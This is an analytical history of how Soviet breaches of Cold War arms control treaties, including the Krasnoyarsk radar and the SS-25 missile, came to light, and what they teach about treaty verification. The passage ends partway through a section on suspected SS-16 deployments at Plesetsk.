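# Soviet arms control violations revealed after the Cold War and their lessons for treaty verification

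## The treaties and how compliance was meant to be checked

Between 1963 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted agreements that limited their nuclear tests, long-range missiles and missile defences and outlawed biological weapons. In the 1980s the administration of President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking most of them, and Soviet officials denied it. Evidence that could settle many of these disputes came out from 1989 on, as the Soviet Union opened up and then collapsed. It came from defectors, official admissions, foreign visits to secret sites and, later, researchers' study of internal Soviet papers. Some of the accusations proved right and others wrong. The gravest violation, a biological weapons program, was far larger than Western governments had supposed.

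The agreements varied a good deal in their wording, which defined what counted as a violation, and in their means of checking compliance, which affected whether anyone noticed one.

### What each agreement banned

The oldest of the agreements, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, forbids the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but lets states make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took force in 1975, goes much further for germs and toxins, the poisons that living things produce. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987), a report to Congress, summarises the convention as a ban on developing, producing, possessing and transferring them, along with the equipment to deliver them. The convention makes an exception for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as work on vaccines, so the same culture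 of anthrax bacteria can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another, depending on what its owners mean to do with it. It provided for no inspectors, partly because Western governments thought biological weapons had little military value. A government that suspected a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

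The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. They were left out partly because the American and Soviet governments could not agree how many inspections a complete ban would need, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a guide for members of Congress. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) of 1974 capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT, from 31 March 1976. Nobody could measure a distant explosion exactly, so the two sides agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, though both said they would observe it. The Reagan administration held that, even before ratification, customary international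 law bound them not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. One of these, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile defence sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. It also banned each country from defending its whole national territory or laying the groundwork to do so. The treaty set separate rules for large radars because they take years to build and a country could build them well before the interceptors they would guide. Early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the national territory and face outward. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that radars in this position could detect an attack but could not track missiles flying over the country or guide interceptors. Radars for tracking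 objects in space or monitoring treaties could be placed anywhere.

Its companion, the SALT I Interim Agreement, froze offensive missile forces at roughly their existing levels. Neither side could start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but it had to dismantle an older launcher for each one beyond 740. The Vladivostok Agreement of 1974 gave October 1977 as the Interim Agreement's end date, but both governments went on observing the limits after that.

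These agreements counted launchers rather than missiles because remote sensors could follow launchers more easily. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA official who had worked on the talks, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that American planners had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers for this reason around 1966.

SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, was more ambitious. It set ceilings on missile launchers and heavy bombers, allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental missile, and restricted changes to existing ones. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments promised to abide by it. In May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would stop doing so.

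In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to announce in advance any military exercise of more than 25,000 soldiers, and they could choose to invite foreign observers. The last agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) points out that it was the first US treaty to let American and Soviet inspectors work in each other's countries.

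| Agreement | Kind of obligation | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Legal | None of its own |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Legal | Remote sensors |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Legal | No inspections; consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Legal, with no end date | Remote sensors; a consultative commission |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Legal until October 1977, then political | Remote sensors; the same commission |
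| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Unratified until 1990; legal in Washington's view | Remote sensors, chiefly seismometers |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Political | Advance notices; observers at the host's choice |
| SALT II (1979) | Political | Remote sensors; the same commission; a basic exchange of numbers |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Legal | Remote sensors; detailed data exchanges; inspectors; a commission of its own |

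### National technical means

Diplomats called the remote sensors "national technical means." These were satellites, radars, listening posts and seismometers that each state operated itself, from outside the other's territory. Woolf notes that both countries would have operated them for ordinary intelligence even without treaties. In the 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change existing construction or assembly practices.

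None of the agreements defined national technical means. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, American negotiators usually said this was because the Soviet Union would not recognise American intelligence stations in third countries as legitimate, and the United States would not accept a definition that excluded them. Leaving the term undefined also avoided long bargaining and allowed for new technology.

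The drawback was that the two sides could disagree over whether a particular net, roof or coded signal counted as concealment. SALT II prohibited the deliberate denial of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, only when the denial impeded verification, and it did not list the data that verification required. In practice, as Woolf observes, the country testing the missile decided what to encrypt. Graybeal defended the general wording to the senators, arguing that a precise list would have told Soviet engineers which channels the Americans needed and that general wording left Washington freer to object. This argument is reasonable, but the wording also made it easier for Moscow to reject American objections.

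### From a photograph to a verdict

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification means judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) places that judgment at the political level. The result is a compliance judgment, the formal finding that a government adopts and acts on.

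A dispute in the 1970s illustrates the steps of monitoring, verification and compliance judgment. In 1973, American analysts monitoring Soviet missile sites determined that crews were building extra silos of an unfamiliar design at a number of them. The analysts could describe the silos within months, but not yet say what they were for. If the silos were meant to hold intercontinental missiles, they violated the Interim Agreement's freeze on new launchers. The Soviet side answered that they were hardened control posts from which officers would launch missiles in neighbouring silos. Verification meant deciding between these two explanations, which took further intelligence and several rounds of talks. The US government made its compliance judgment early in 1977, about four years after the dispute began. It accepted that the silos served for launch control and closed the discussion, but kept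 watching in case something changed.

These judgments also varied in strength. In 1987, Reagan listed one clear, one probable and one potential violation of the ABM Treaty alone, along with several matters where the evidence was ambiguous or insufficient. These distinctions matter when comparing the accusations with what came out later.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Complaints about compliance with the SALT agreements went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up in December 1972. It had no independent staff and no judge. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The Commission also wrote the detailed rules for dismantling surplus weapons.

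In the American system of the late 1970s, intelligence agencies compared what they saw with the treaty text, an interagency group reviewed anything doubtful, and the president decided whether to raise it. If he did, the American commissioner put the question to his Soviet counterpart. The two sides exchanged explanations, sometimes over several sessions, until the complaining government was satisfied, the other changed its conduct, or the matter moved elsewhere. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor as commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the privacy of these proceedings encouraged candid talk, but conceded that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. Graybeal added that privacy let either side ask about an ambiguous activity before outsiders declared the treaty broken.

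By 1979 the United States had raised eight matters and the Soviet Union five. They ended in different ways:

- By early 1976 the Soviet Union was due to have dismantled 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines. Before the Americans could complain, Soviet representatives admitted that 41 were unfinished. They promised to complete the work by 1 June, agreed to hold back further submarines from sea trials until then, and kept to both terms.
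- Soviet representatives objected to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet that American crews placed over missile silos during construction work. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather. They nonetheless cut the size by almost half in 1977, and gave the shelters up in May 1979 when the Soviet side was still not satisfied.
- The Soviet SS-19 missile was much bigger than the "light" missiles it replaced. The Interim Agreement, however, contained no agreed definition of a heavy missile, only an American statement that the Soviet delegation had rejected. The United States did not call the SS-19 a violation, and the negotiators of SALT II settled the definition by weight.

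Graybeal concluded that the Commission worked. The record supports him for disputes like these, though none of them required either government to give up something it badly wanted. A harder test came in the 1980s, and accounts of it conflict. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the first Reagan administration played the Commission down, while press reports of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder. Reagan told Congress that his officials had raised the SALT II violations there for three years and that the Soviet Union had corrected none of them. Yet the Commission continued to work. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, reported that the Commission's spring 1985 session produced new agreed texts on the ABM Treaty and on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Podvig and Woolf offer the most plausible explanation, which is that such bodies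 find technical solutions when both governments want to avoid a political fight and stall when they do not.

The Commission's remit also stopped at the SALT agreements and a 1971 accord on preventing accidental nuclear war. Biological weapons lay outside it.

### How much checking was enough

No set of sensors or inspectors could catch every violation, so American officials needed a standard for deciding whether a treaty was safe to sign. In the 1970s they asked for "adequate" verification, meaning high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. Reagan's officials thought this was too lax and called their own standard "effective" verification. They argued that the Soviet Union would break rules even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it ignored those violations. Woolf found that the two standards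 sounded much alike in Senate testimony.

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, gave the usual definition of effective verification during the INF hearings. If the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, he said, the United States should detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". In 1992, when the Senate was considering the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk" to American security. Hafemeister quotes both statements in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

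Nitze's test has three parts: the violation must matter militarily, detection must come early enough, and the victim must be able to respond. A few hidden missiles would fail the first part because they would hardly shift a balance of thousands of warheads. Many American critics of arms control doubted the third part most. As Woolf recounts, they expected Washington to lack the weapons or the will to respond, however good its evidence. Baker's addition covers violations that are too small to matter individually but may still show how a government regards its promises. Both versions assume that someone can say how much cheating would be significant. That is feasible for missile launchers but much harder for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample.

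### Chronology, 1972–1992

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The BWC opens for signature. The United States and the Soviet Union sign the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement and set up the Standing Consultative Commission. |
| 1974 | The two countries sign the TTBT. |
| 1975 | The BWC takes force. Thirty-five states sign the Helsinki Final Act. The first compliance complaints reach the Commission. |
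| 1979 | Anthrax kills residents of the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The two countries sign SALT II. |
| 1981 | The United States alleges that Soviet allies are using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. |
| 1983 | The United States raises the radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in the Commission. |
| 1984 | Reagan sends Congress the first of his noncompliance reports. |
| 1986 | The United States stops observing SALT II. |
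| 1987 | Three members of Congress visit the Krasnoyarsk radar. The two countries sign the INF Treaty. |
| 1988 | INF inspections begin. American scientists measure a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. |
| 1989 | The Soviet Union agrees to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director in Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the biological weapons program, defects to Britain. |
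| 1990 | East Germany discloses that it holds Soviet-made SS-23 missiles. The United States withdraws its charge that Soviet tests had probably exceeded 150 kilotons. |
| 1991 | American and British experts visit Biopreparat sites. The Soviet Union dissolves. |
| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledges the biological weapons program. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, moves to the United States. |

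## Satellite photographs and the Krasnoyarsk radar

Satellites were well suited to checking the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars, because such radars are enormous and a photograph shows where they stand and which way they face. In July 1983, American analysts found one where the treaty did not allow it, at Abalakovo, a small town north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk and hundreds of kilometres from any border.

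### What the photographs showed

The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report that the US government later declassified in part, describes two buildings 840 metres apart. One carried a transmitting antenna 45 metres long and 37 metres high, the other a receiving antenna of 95 by 86 metres. Both were phased arrays, flat faces covered with many small fixed antennas. Operators steer the beam electronically, without moving the structure, so they can follow many objects at once.

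The radar stood about 760 kilometres north of the nearest border, but its antennas faced north-east, across Siberia. The Soviet border in that direction was 4,600 kilometres away, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which instructed American delegates to a 1988 review of the treaty.

Satellites did not detect the site until construction was well under way. By the time of the first photograph, workers had finished the transmitter's frame and fitted antenna elements over three-quarters of its face. Cloud hid the receiver. Analysts compared this progress with the construction of similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The delay in detection did little harm because the radar was still years from operating.

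To work out what the radar was for, the analysts measured how far its antennas leaned back and found an angle of 20 degrees. The older Soviet early-warning radars had the same angle and could follow approaching warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees above it. Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined faces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. The battle-management radars around Moscow, which had the one missile defence system the treaty allowed the Soviet Union, leaned back 25 degrees. These radars track incoming warheads until other radars take over and guide the interceptors. The Abalakovo radar's buildings also closely resembled those of four other new Soviet radars, and its field of view filled a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. The analysts concluded that it was for early warning.

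### Why the treaty kept such radars on the border

In Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty (1972), each side promised not to deploy early-warning radars in the future "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward".

A border radar of this kind cannot track warheads once they have passed over it, whereas a radar deep inside the country can track them as they descend towards targets in front of it. This helps its operators predict where each warhead will fall and assign interceptors to it. Nearby interceptors can also protect an inland radar from attack. A country that wanted a nationwide defence would therefore want large radars in the interior, and the ban meant that building them would give the other side years of warning.

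An agreed statement attached to the treaty extended the limits to large phased-array radars in general. The State Department lists five exceptions, but only those for tracking objects in space and for monitoring treaties could justify a radar at Abalakovo.

### The space-tracking explanation

Soviet officials said that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked objects in space, which was partly true. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that Soviet planners wanted all their large radars to contribute to space surveillance, and this one would certainly have done so. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora, in northern Russia, and Gabala, in Azerbaijan, and Podvig concludes that it should have counted as an early-warning radar too. He adds that the Soviet leadership had hoped to avoid trouble with the treaty by classifying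 it as a space-surveillance radar.

American officials rejected the claim on technical grounds, which the State Department's instructions set out in detail:

- The antennas pointed at the horizon, where missiles first appear, rather than higher up, where a satellite tracker would look.
- The radar could not follow spacecraft launched from the existing Soviet ranges as they entered orbit or landed.
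- It could not see American satellites on their first orbit after launch from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.
- It could track some satellites in medium and high orbits, but they would pass through its view only rarely, and other Soviet radars were better suited to the work.

Soviet representatives answered the first point by saying that the beam's "electrical axis" would differ from the direction the face pointed. This is possible in principle, because a phased array can steer its beam, but it does not explain why engineers who wanted to watch space would build the face at an angle best suited to watching the horizon.

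### Two American accusations

The US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking Article VI(b) because of the radar's type, position and direction. It also said that the radar might form part of a forbidden nationwide missile defence. Reagan's report to Congress in March 1987 called the radar "a clear violation" but said only that the radar and other Soviet activities suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a nationwide defence.

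Few people in Washington doubted that the radar breached the treaty. In February 1987, the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that called it a clear violation. Prominent supporters of arms control agreed, including Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty.

US officials disagreed over the charge that the Soviet Union was building a nationwide missile defence. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, had made the charge early in *Soviet SALT Cheating*, which argued that the radar would improve Soviet "ABM battle-management". Inside the Defense Department, Assistant Secretary Richard Perle said that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defence. CIA officials agreed that the radar broke the treaty but were less sure about its military use. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially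 Quite Vulnerable'* that the CIA's Lawrence Gershwin told Congress that Soviet operators could pass the radar's tracking data to other radars that would direct interceptors. Gershwin added that this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide system. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director of intelligence, wrote that analysts disagreed about whether the radar suited missile defence. It was a large fixed target, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might blind it.

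The design partly supports the doubters. A radar's beam spreads by an angle roughly equal to its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. Podvig gives a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres and a receiver 80 metres across for radars of the Krasnoyarsk type, which makes the beam about 20 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. His figures for the battle-management radar built outside Moscow in the 1980s imply a beam less than one kilometre wide at that distance. Operators can locate a target more precisely than the width of the beam, but the difference between the two radars is still large. Gershwin's point still holds, since operators can use a coarse track to aim a more precise radar.

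The best argument that the radar was meant for battle management was its location. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a Washington Times article of August 1985, described a secret report that ruled out early warning. According to the report, a radar on the north-eastern border would have given six more minutes' notice of an attack. That is a serious loss, since a missile fired from a submarine in the North Atlantic takes 17 to 22 minutes to reach Moscow, by Podvig's estimate. In a 1988 letter to Reagan, twenty senators also argued, in effect, that Soviet planners who wanted warning would not have given up so much of it. They added that the radar was very powerful and stood near fields of Soviet intercontinental missiles.

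### The visit of September 1987

Soviet officials then let three Democratic members of the House, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, spend four hours at the site with four congressional staff members and two scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that the group walked through several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of videotape, and collected concrete samples. They found shoddy construction, at least two years of work still to do, and no reinforced walls to withstand a nuclear blast.

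Satellites could not easily show the quality of the radar's walls, but it bears on the radar's purpose. A radar meant to direct a battle against nuclear missiles should have some protection from them, so the poor workmanship made the Defense Department's theory less likely. The evidence is not decisive, because poor workmanship is common and Soviet engineers might have relied on interceptors to protect the site.

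The visitors also announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". The treaty's wording gives this view a little support, because it expressly counts missile defence components still under construction, whereas Article VI(b) only forbids a country to "deploy" early-warning radars. But a rule meant to give years of warning would be useless if it applied only once the radar was switched on. The State Department held to its finding, and its spokesman, Charles Redman, cautioned against drawing conclusions from a single visit made when the Soviet Union wanted good publicity.

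The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* gave a fair account of what Americans knew. They knew that the radar broke the treaty and that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same job legally, but nobody in the United States knew why the Soviet Union had built it there.

### Why the Soviet Union built it there

Soviet sources later explained much about the decision to build the radar near Krasnoyarsk. Podvig dates the decision to September 1979, when the Soviet government approved a plan for a chain of new early-warning radars, including this one to cover the north-east. The government had signed SALT II only three months earlier, so Reagan had good grounds for his complaint that Soviet officials were planning a violation while they negotiated a new agreement.

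The fullest account of the choice of site comes from Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet experts who took part in arms control negotiations and published *The Big Five* in 1995. Michael Krepon, an American arms control scholar, quotes them in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). Building at a site that the treaty allowed, such as one near Norilsk in the far north, would have meant working in brutal weather with no infrastructure. Building near Krasnoyarsk was much easier. After long internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff swung the decision towards Krasnoyarsk, with cost as the deciding factor. Savel'yev and Detinov add that nobody imagined how much political trouble the choice would cause.

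This explains why planners might accept six minutes' less warning. It also fits Podvig's view that they needed the system to detect a massive attack that could destroy their ability to retaliate, and tolerated gaps and delays elsewhere. In his judgment, the only American missiles that could have exploited a gap in the north-east were on submarines in the Pacific, and these were not accurate or powerful enough for a disarming first strike.

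Savel'yev and Detinov were writing long after the event and had reason to prefer an innocent-sounding motive, so a Soviet note from the time is valuable. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced the interior. Katayev (1986) said it was meant to cover the north-eastern direction of missile threat. He also recorded that Soviet representatives had repeatedly told the Americans it was for space surveillance. Nine months later, Soviet hosts were still telling the visiting members of Congress the same thing.

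In November 1987, the internal paper *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* advised the party leadership on how to handle the American charges before a summit. Its signatories, including Zaikov, Chebrikov and Shevardnadze, did not deny the charge about Krasnoyarsk, but they dismissed "all other" accusations as untrue, including the one that Soviet radars were laying the basis for a territorial defence. Officials can repeat a public line even in private, so this denial is only moderate evidence against a nationwide defence, but it agrees with Katayev's note and with the radar's design.

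The early-warning purpose is thus well established, and it is consistent with Russia's decision to put a new early-warning radar into service in the same area, at Yeniseysk, in 2017, long after the United States had left the treaty. The claim that cost decided the site rests mainly on participants' memories. Satellite photographs were enough to prove the breach, because Article VI(b) depends on features visible in them. They could not establish the motive, because in 1983 an early-warning radar sited to save money would have looked much the same from orbit as the first piece of a nationwide defence.

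### The American radars at Thule and Fylingdales

Soviet officials responded by accusing the United States of a violation. The United States had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, and in the 1980s it began replacing them with large phased arrays. Zaikov and colleagues argued that Article VI forbade such radars outside national territory.

American lawyers replied that the ban covered only radars deployed "in the future". Both stations had existed in 1972, and the treaty did not prohibit either side from modernising them. The State Department held that the treaty exempted the sites themselves, regardless of the equipment there. It also noted in its instructions that the Soviet Union had claimed a right to replace its own ageing early-warning radars with phased arrays.

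On the treaty's text alone, the Soviet argument is stronger. Neither station is on the periphery of American territory, and Article VI(b) makes no exception for replacements. Article VII allows modernisation and replacement, but only for missile defence systems and their components, and the State Department itself insisted that these radars were not such components. The new radars also used the technology that the agreed statement specifically limited. Fylingdales is the harder of the two to defend because its three faces were to cover every direction, and the treaty required such radars to face outward.

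The American case is stronger when judged by the treaty's purpose. Radars in Greenland and England could contribute little to defending the United States, and Washington never hid what they were for. The two radars were probably technical violations that did little to undermine the treaty. They did not make the Krasnoyarsk radar lawful, since the Soviet Union had built it on a new site with no old early-warning radar to replace.

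### Bargaining, admission and demolition

The Soviet leadership at first tried to trade the radar for American concessions. Zaikov and colleagues recalled offers to mothball it if the Americans did the same at Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Washington refused and demanded that both buildings be demolished and their foundations blown up. It said it would sign no new strategic arms treaty until that happened.

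The Reagan administration was less sure what else to do. In July 1988, it debated whether to declare a "material breach", a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose, which would have allowed the United States to suspend all or part of the ABM Treaty. Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell) to President Reagan* records the arguments. Most officials thought the radar qualified, but no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and opponents warned that a declaration followed by no action would look weak. Reagan never made one. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes his diary from two days before he left office in January 1989, where he wrote that there was no longer time. Critics of arms control had long feared that Washington would detect violations and then fail to respond. In this case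 it had unusually good evidence and still struggled to agree on a response. Its refusal to sign a new treaty did give it leverage, because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted one.

In October 1988, the Soviet government announced that it would hand the radar to the Academy of Sciences as an international space research centre. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* noted that the government still did not acknowledge a violation, and American officials found the offer insufficient. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze gave way in September 1989, at a meeting with Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming. According to Krepon, he told Baker that the installation was an early-warning radar, that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, and that it would dismantle the radar.

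The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that in a speech to the Soviet parliament on 23 October, Shevardnadze called the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", an open violation of the treaty. Katayev had written the same privately almost three years before. Shevardnadze also said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters" there. He had signed the November 1987 paper that discussed dismantling the equipment, so ignorance cannot explain the last two of those years.

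Demolition was under way by the winter of 1990–91, and many Soviet citizens resented it. FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991), a US government translation of letters to a Moscow newspaper, includes proposals to turn the site into homes for people from the Chernobyl area, a new capital of Siberia or a centre for studying UFOs. One reader complained that the American radars in Greenland and Britain were still operating.

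## Missile telemetry, launch sites and missile defence

Photographs could show that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, but not how much a missile or its payload weighed. Many of SALT II's rules concerned these weights, which American analysts had to work out mainly from Soviet test flights.

### What a test flight revealed

Engineers fit a test missile with sensors that radio their readings to the ground. This telemetry covers acceleration, fuel consumption, engine pressure and the moment each stage separates. American antennas on land near the Soviet Union and on ships, aircraft and satellites picked up these signals from Soviet tests. The United States lost two of its best listening posts, in northern Iran, after the 1979 revolution, just as the SALT II talks were ending.

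Analysts could use these signals to calculate a missile's mass in flight. An engine's thrust divided by the acceleration it produces gives the mass it is pushing. Just before the last stage burns out, that mass is the nearly empty stage plus the payload, so analysts who knew the stage's mass could subtract it to find the payload's. The SALT II text published by the American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, calls the payload "throw-weight" and defines it as the warheads in their protective casings, the devices that aim or release them, and any decoys.

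Encryption kept telemetry readings from American analysts, but SALT II prohibited it only where it impeded verification. This compromise makes sense because telemetry also contains clues to a missile's accuracy and reliability, which the treaty did not limit and neither military wanted to reveal. A total ban on encryption would have exposed that information, but without any restriction the treaty's rules on weight would have been very hard to check.

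In a directive of February 1985, Reagan found that Soviet encryption broke the rule. Anyone listening could tell that the Soviets were encrypting telemetry, so the charge depended on whether the encryption impeded verification. In the same directive, Reagan called the evidence against another missile, the SS-25, "convincing". This was awkward for the charge, because American analysts had evidently learned a good deal despite the encryption.

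But encryption could impede verification without preventing it. The SS-25 finding rested on two years of Soviet tests, and the missile joined its first regiments in 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM*. If encryption caused even part of that delay, it impeded verification. The charge is therefore probably right, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay encryption caused.

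### The SS-25

The one new type of intercontinental missile that SALT II allowed each side had to be a light one. The treaty defined a new type as one that differed from every missile tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 per cent

The Soviet Union used its SALT II allowance of one new type of intercontinental missile on the SS-24, which carried ten warheads. It then tested the SS-25, a mobile single-warhead missile carried on a large truck, and described it as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. SALT II permitted modernisation within limits, and the Soviet names for the SS-13 and SS-25, RS-12 and RS-12M, suggested that the two were related. American officials argued that the SS-25 differed too much from the SS-13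 and was a second new type.

The two governments later exchanged figures that can be used to check these readings. For the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, they declared a throw-weight of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25. Russian missile histories commonly give launch-weights of about 51 tonnes for the SS-13 and about 45 tonnes for the SS-25.

| | SS-13 | SS-25 | Difference | Limit |
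|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw-weight | 600 kg | 1,000 kg | (1,000 − 600) ÷ 600 = +67% | 5% |
| Launch-weight | about 51 t | about 45 t | (45 − 51) ÷ 51 = −12% | 5% |

The throw-weights are unusually good evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that both sides expressly agreed the throw-weights of existing missiles, whereas including a number in the START data did not normally mean that the other side accepted it. The two sides recorded throw-weights to the nearest 50 kg, but even if rounding worked entirely in Moscow's favour, with true values of 625 and 975 kg, the difference would be 56 per cent.

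START had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, so its figures may not match SALT II's definition exactly. A missile that carried its guidance equipment on the last stage might have a lower throw-weight than one that carried it with the warhead. But the SS-13's throw-weight would have to be at least 952 kg for the SS-25 to fall within 5 per cent of it, and a difference in counting rules is unlikely to account for 350 kg. The missiles' launch-weights also differed by more than SALT II allowed. The treaty permitted some larger reductions in weight, but only when a missile carried fewer warheads or decoys, and the SS-25 carried a heavier payload than the SS-13, from which it was supposedly derived.

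The SS-25's ancestry also counts against the Soviet explanation, though compliance with the treaty depended on measurements, not ancestry. The Federation of American Scientists traces the missile to two earlier mobile missiles, the SS-16 and SS-20. Soviet officials could hardly present it as a modernised SS-16, because SALT II banned that missile.

Reagan also argued that even if the SS-25 was an existing type of missile, its warhead was too light. If an existing type carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Otherwise a country could test a missile with one small warhead and a lot of spare capacity, then add more warheads later. Based on the throw-weight declared under START, the SS-25's warhead would have needed to weigh at least 500 kg. The declarations do not list the warhead's weight separately, so they cannot settle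 this point. The rule would not apply once the SS-25 counted as a new type, because it covered only missiles tested before May 1979.

Later descriptions agree with the American reading. The START text in the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1991) lists the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate types. A paper from Moscow's Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies calls the SS-24 and SS-25 new types that the Soviet Union deployed in the 1980s. Neither document is a ruling on SALT II, so the calculation is stronger evidence. The US government never withdrew the charge, and Hafemeister notes that it still listed the SS-25 among the clearest violations in March 1993.

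The violation was not trivial. *A note on mobile missiles* (Podvig, 2021) reports that the Soviet Union had 243 SS-25s by about 1990. Their mobility broke no rule by then, because SALT II's temporary ban on mobile launchers would have lapsed at the end of 1981. An internal Soviet note that Podvig translated describes mobile missiles as retaliatory weapons and estimates that they could hit up to 80 targets in the United States. The SS-25 made the Soviet force harder to destroy, but it added little to Moscow's ability to strike first because each missile carried only one warhead.

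### The SS-16 at Plesetsk

In SALT II the Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, or to make its third stage, its warhead casing or the device that aimed the warhead. The ban covered these parts because the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit, used the SS-16's first two stages. A hidden stock of the banned parts might have let the Soviet Union turn SS-20s into intercontinental missiles.

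American suspicion centred on Plesetsk, the northern test range where Soviet crews had flight-tested the SS-16 between 1972 and 1976. The CIA's *Mobile Missile-Related Activity at Plesetsk Missile/Space Test Center SSM, USSR* (1980) describes satellite photographs of two bases there. In 1979, analysts counted eight groups of troops at one base and five at the other, where vehicle tracks led into an eleven-bay garage. They also saw new barracks, canvas-covered structures and mock-ups of missile vehicles like those at SS-20 training sites.

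None of this proved that SS-16s were on duty. The support vehicles for the SS-16 and SS-20 looked the same, thick conifer forest hid vehicles, and cloud covered the area for long periods. The analysts found "no direct evidence" that the bases were operational and thought that crews might be training or checking equipment. In a 1985 directive, Reagan called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the activity a "probable violation".

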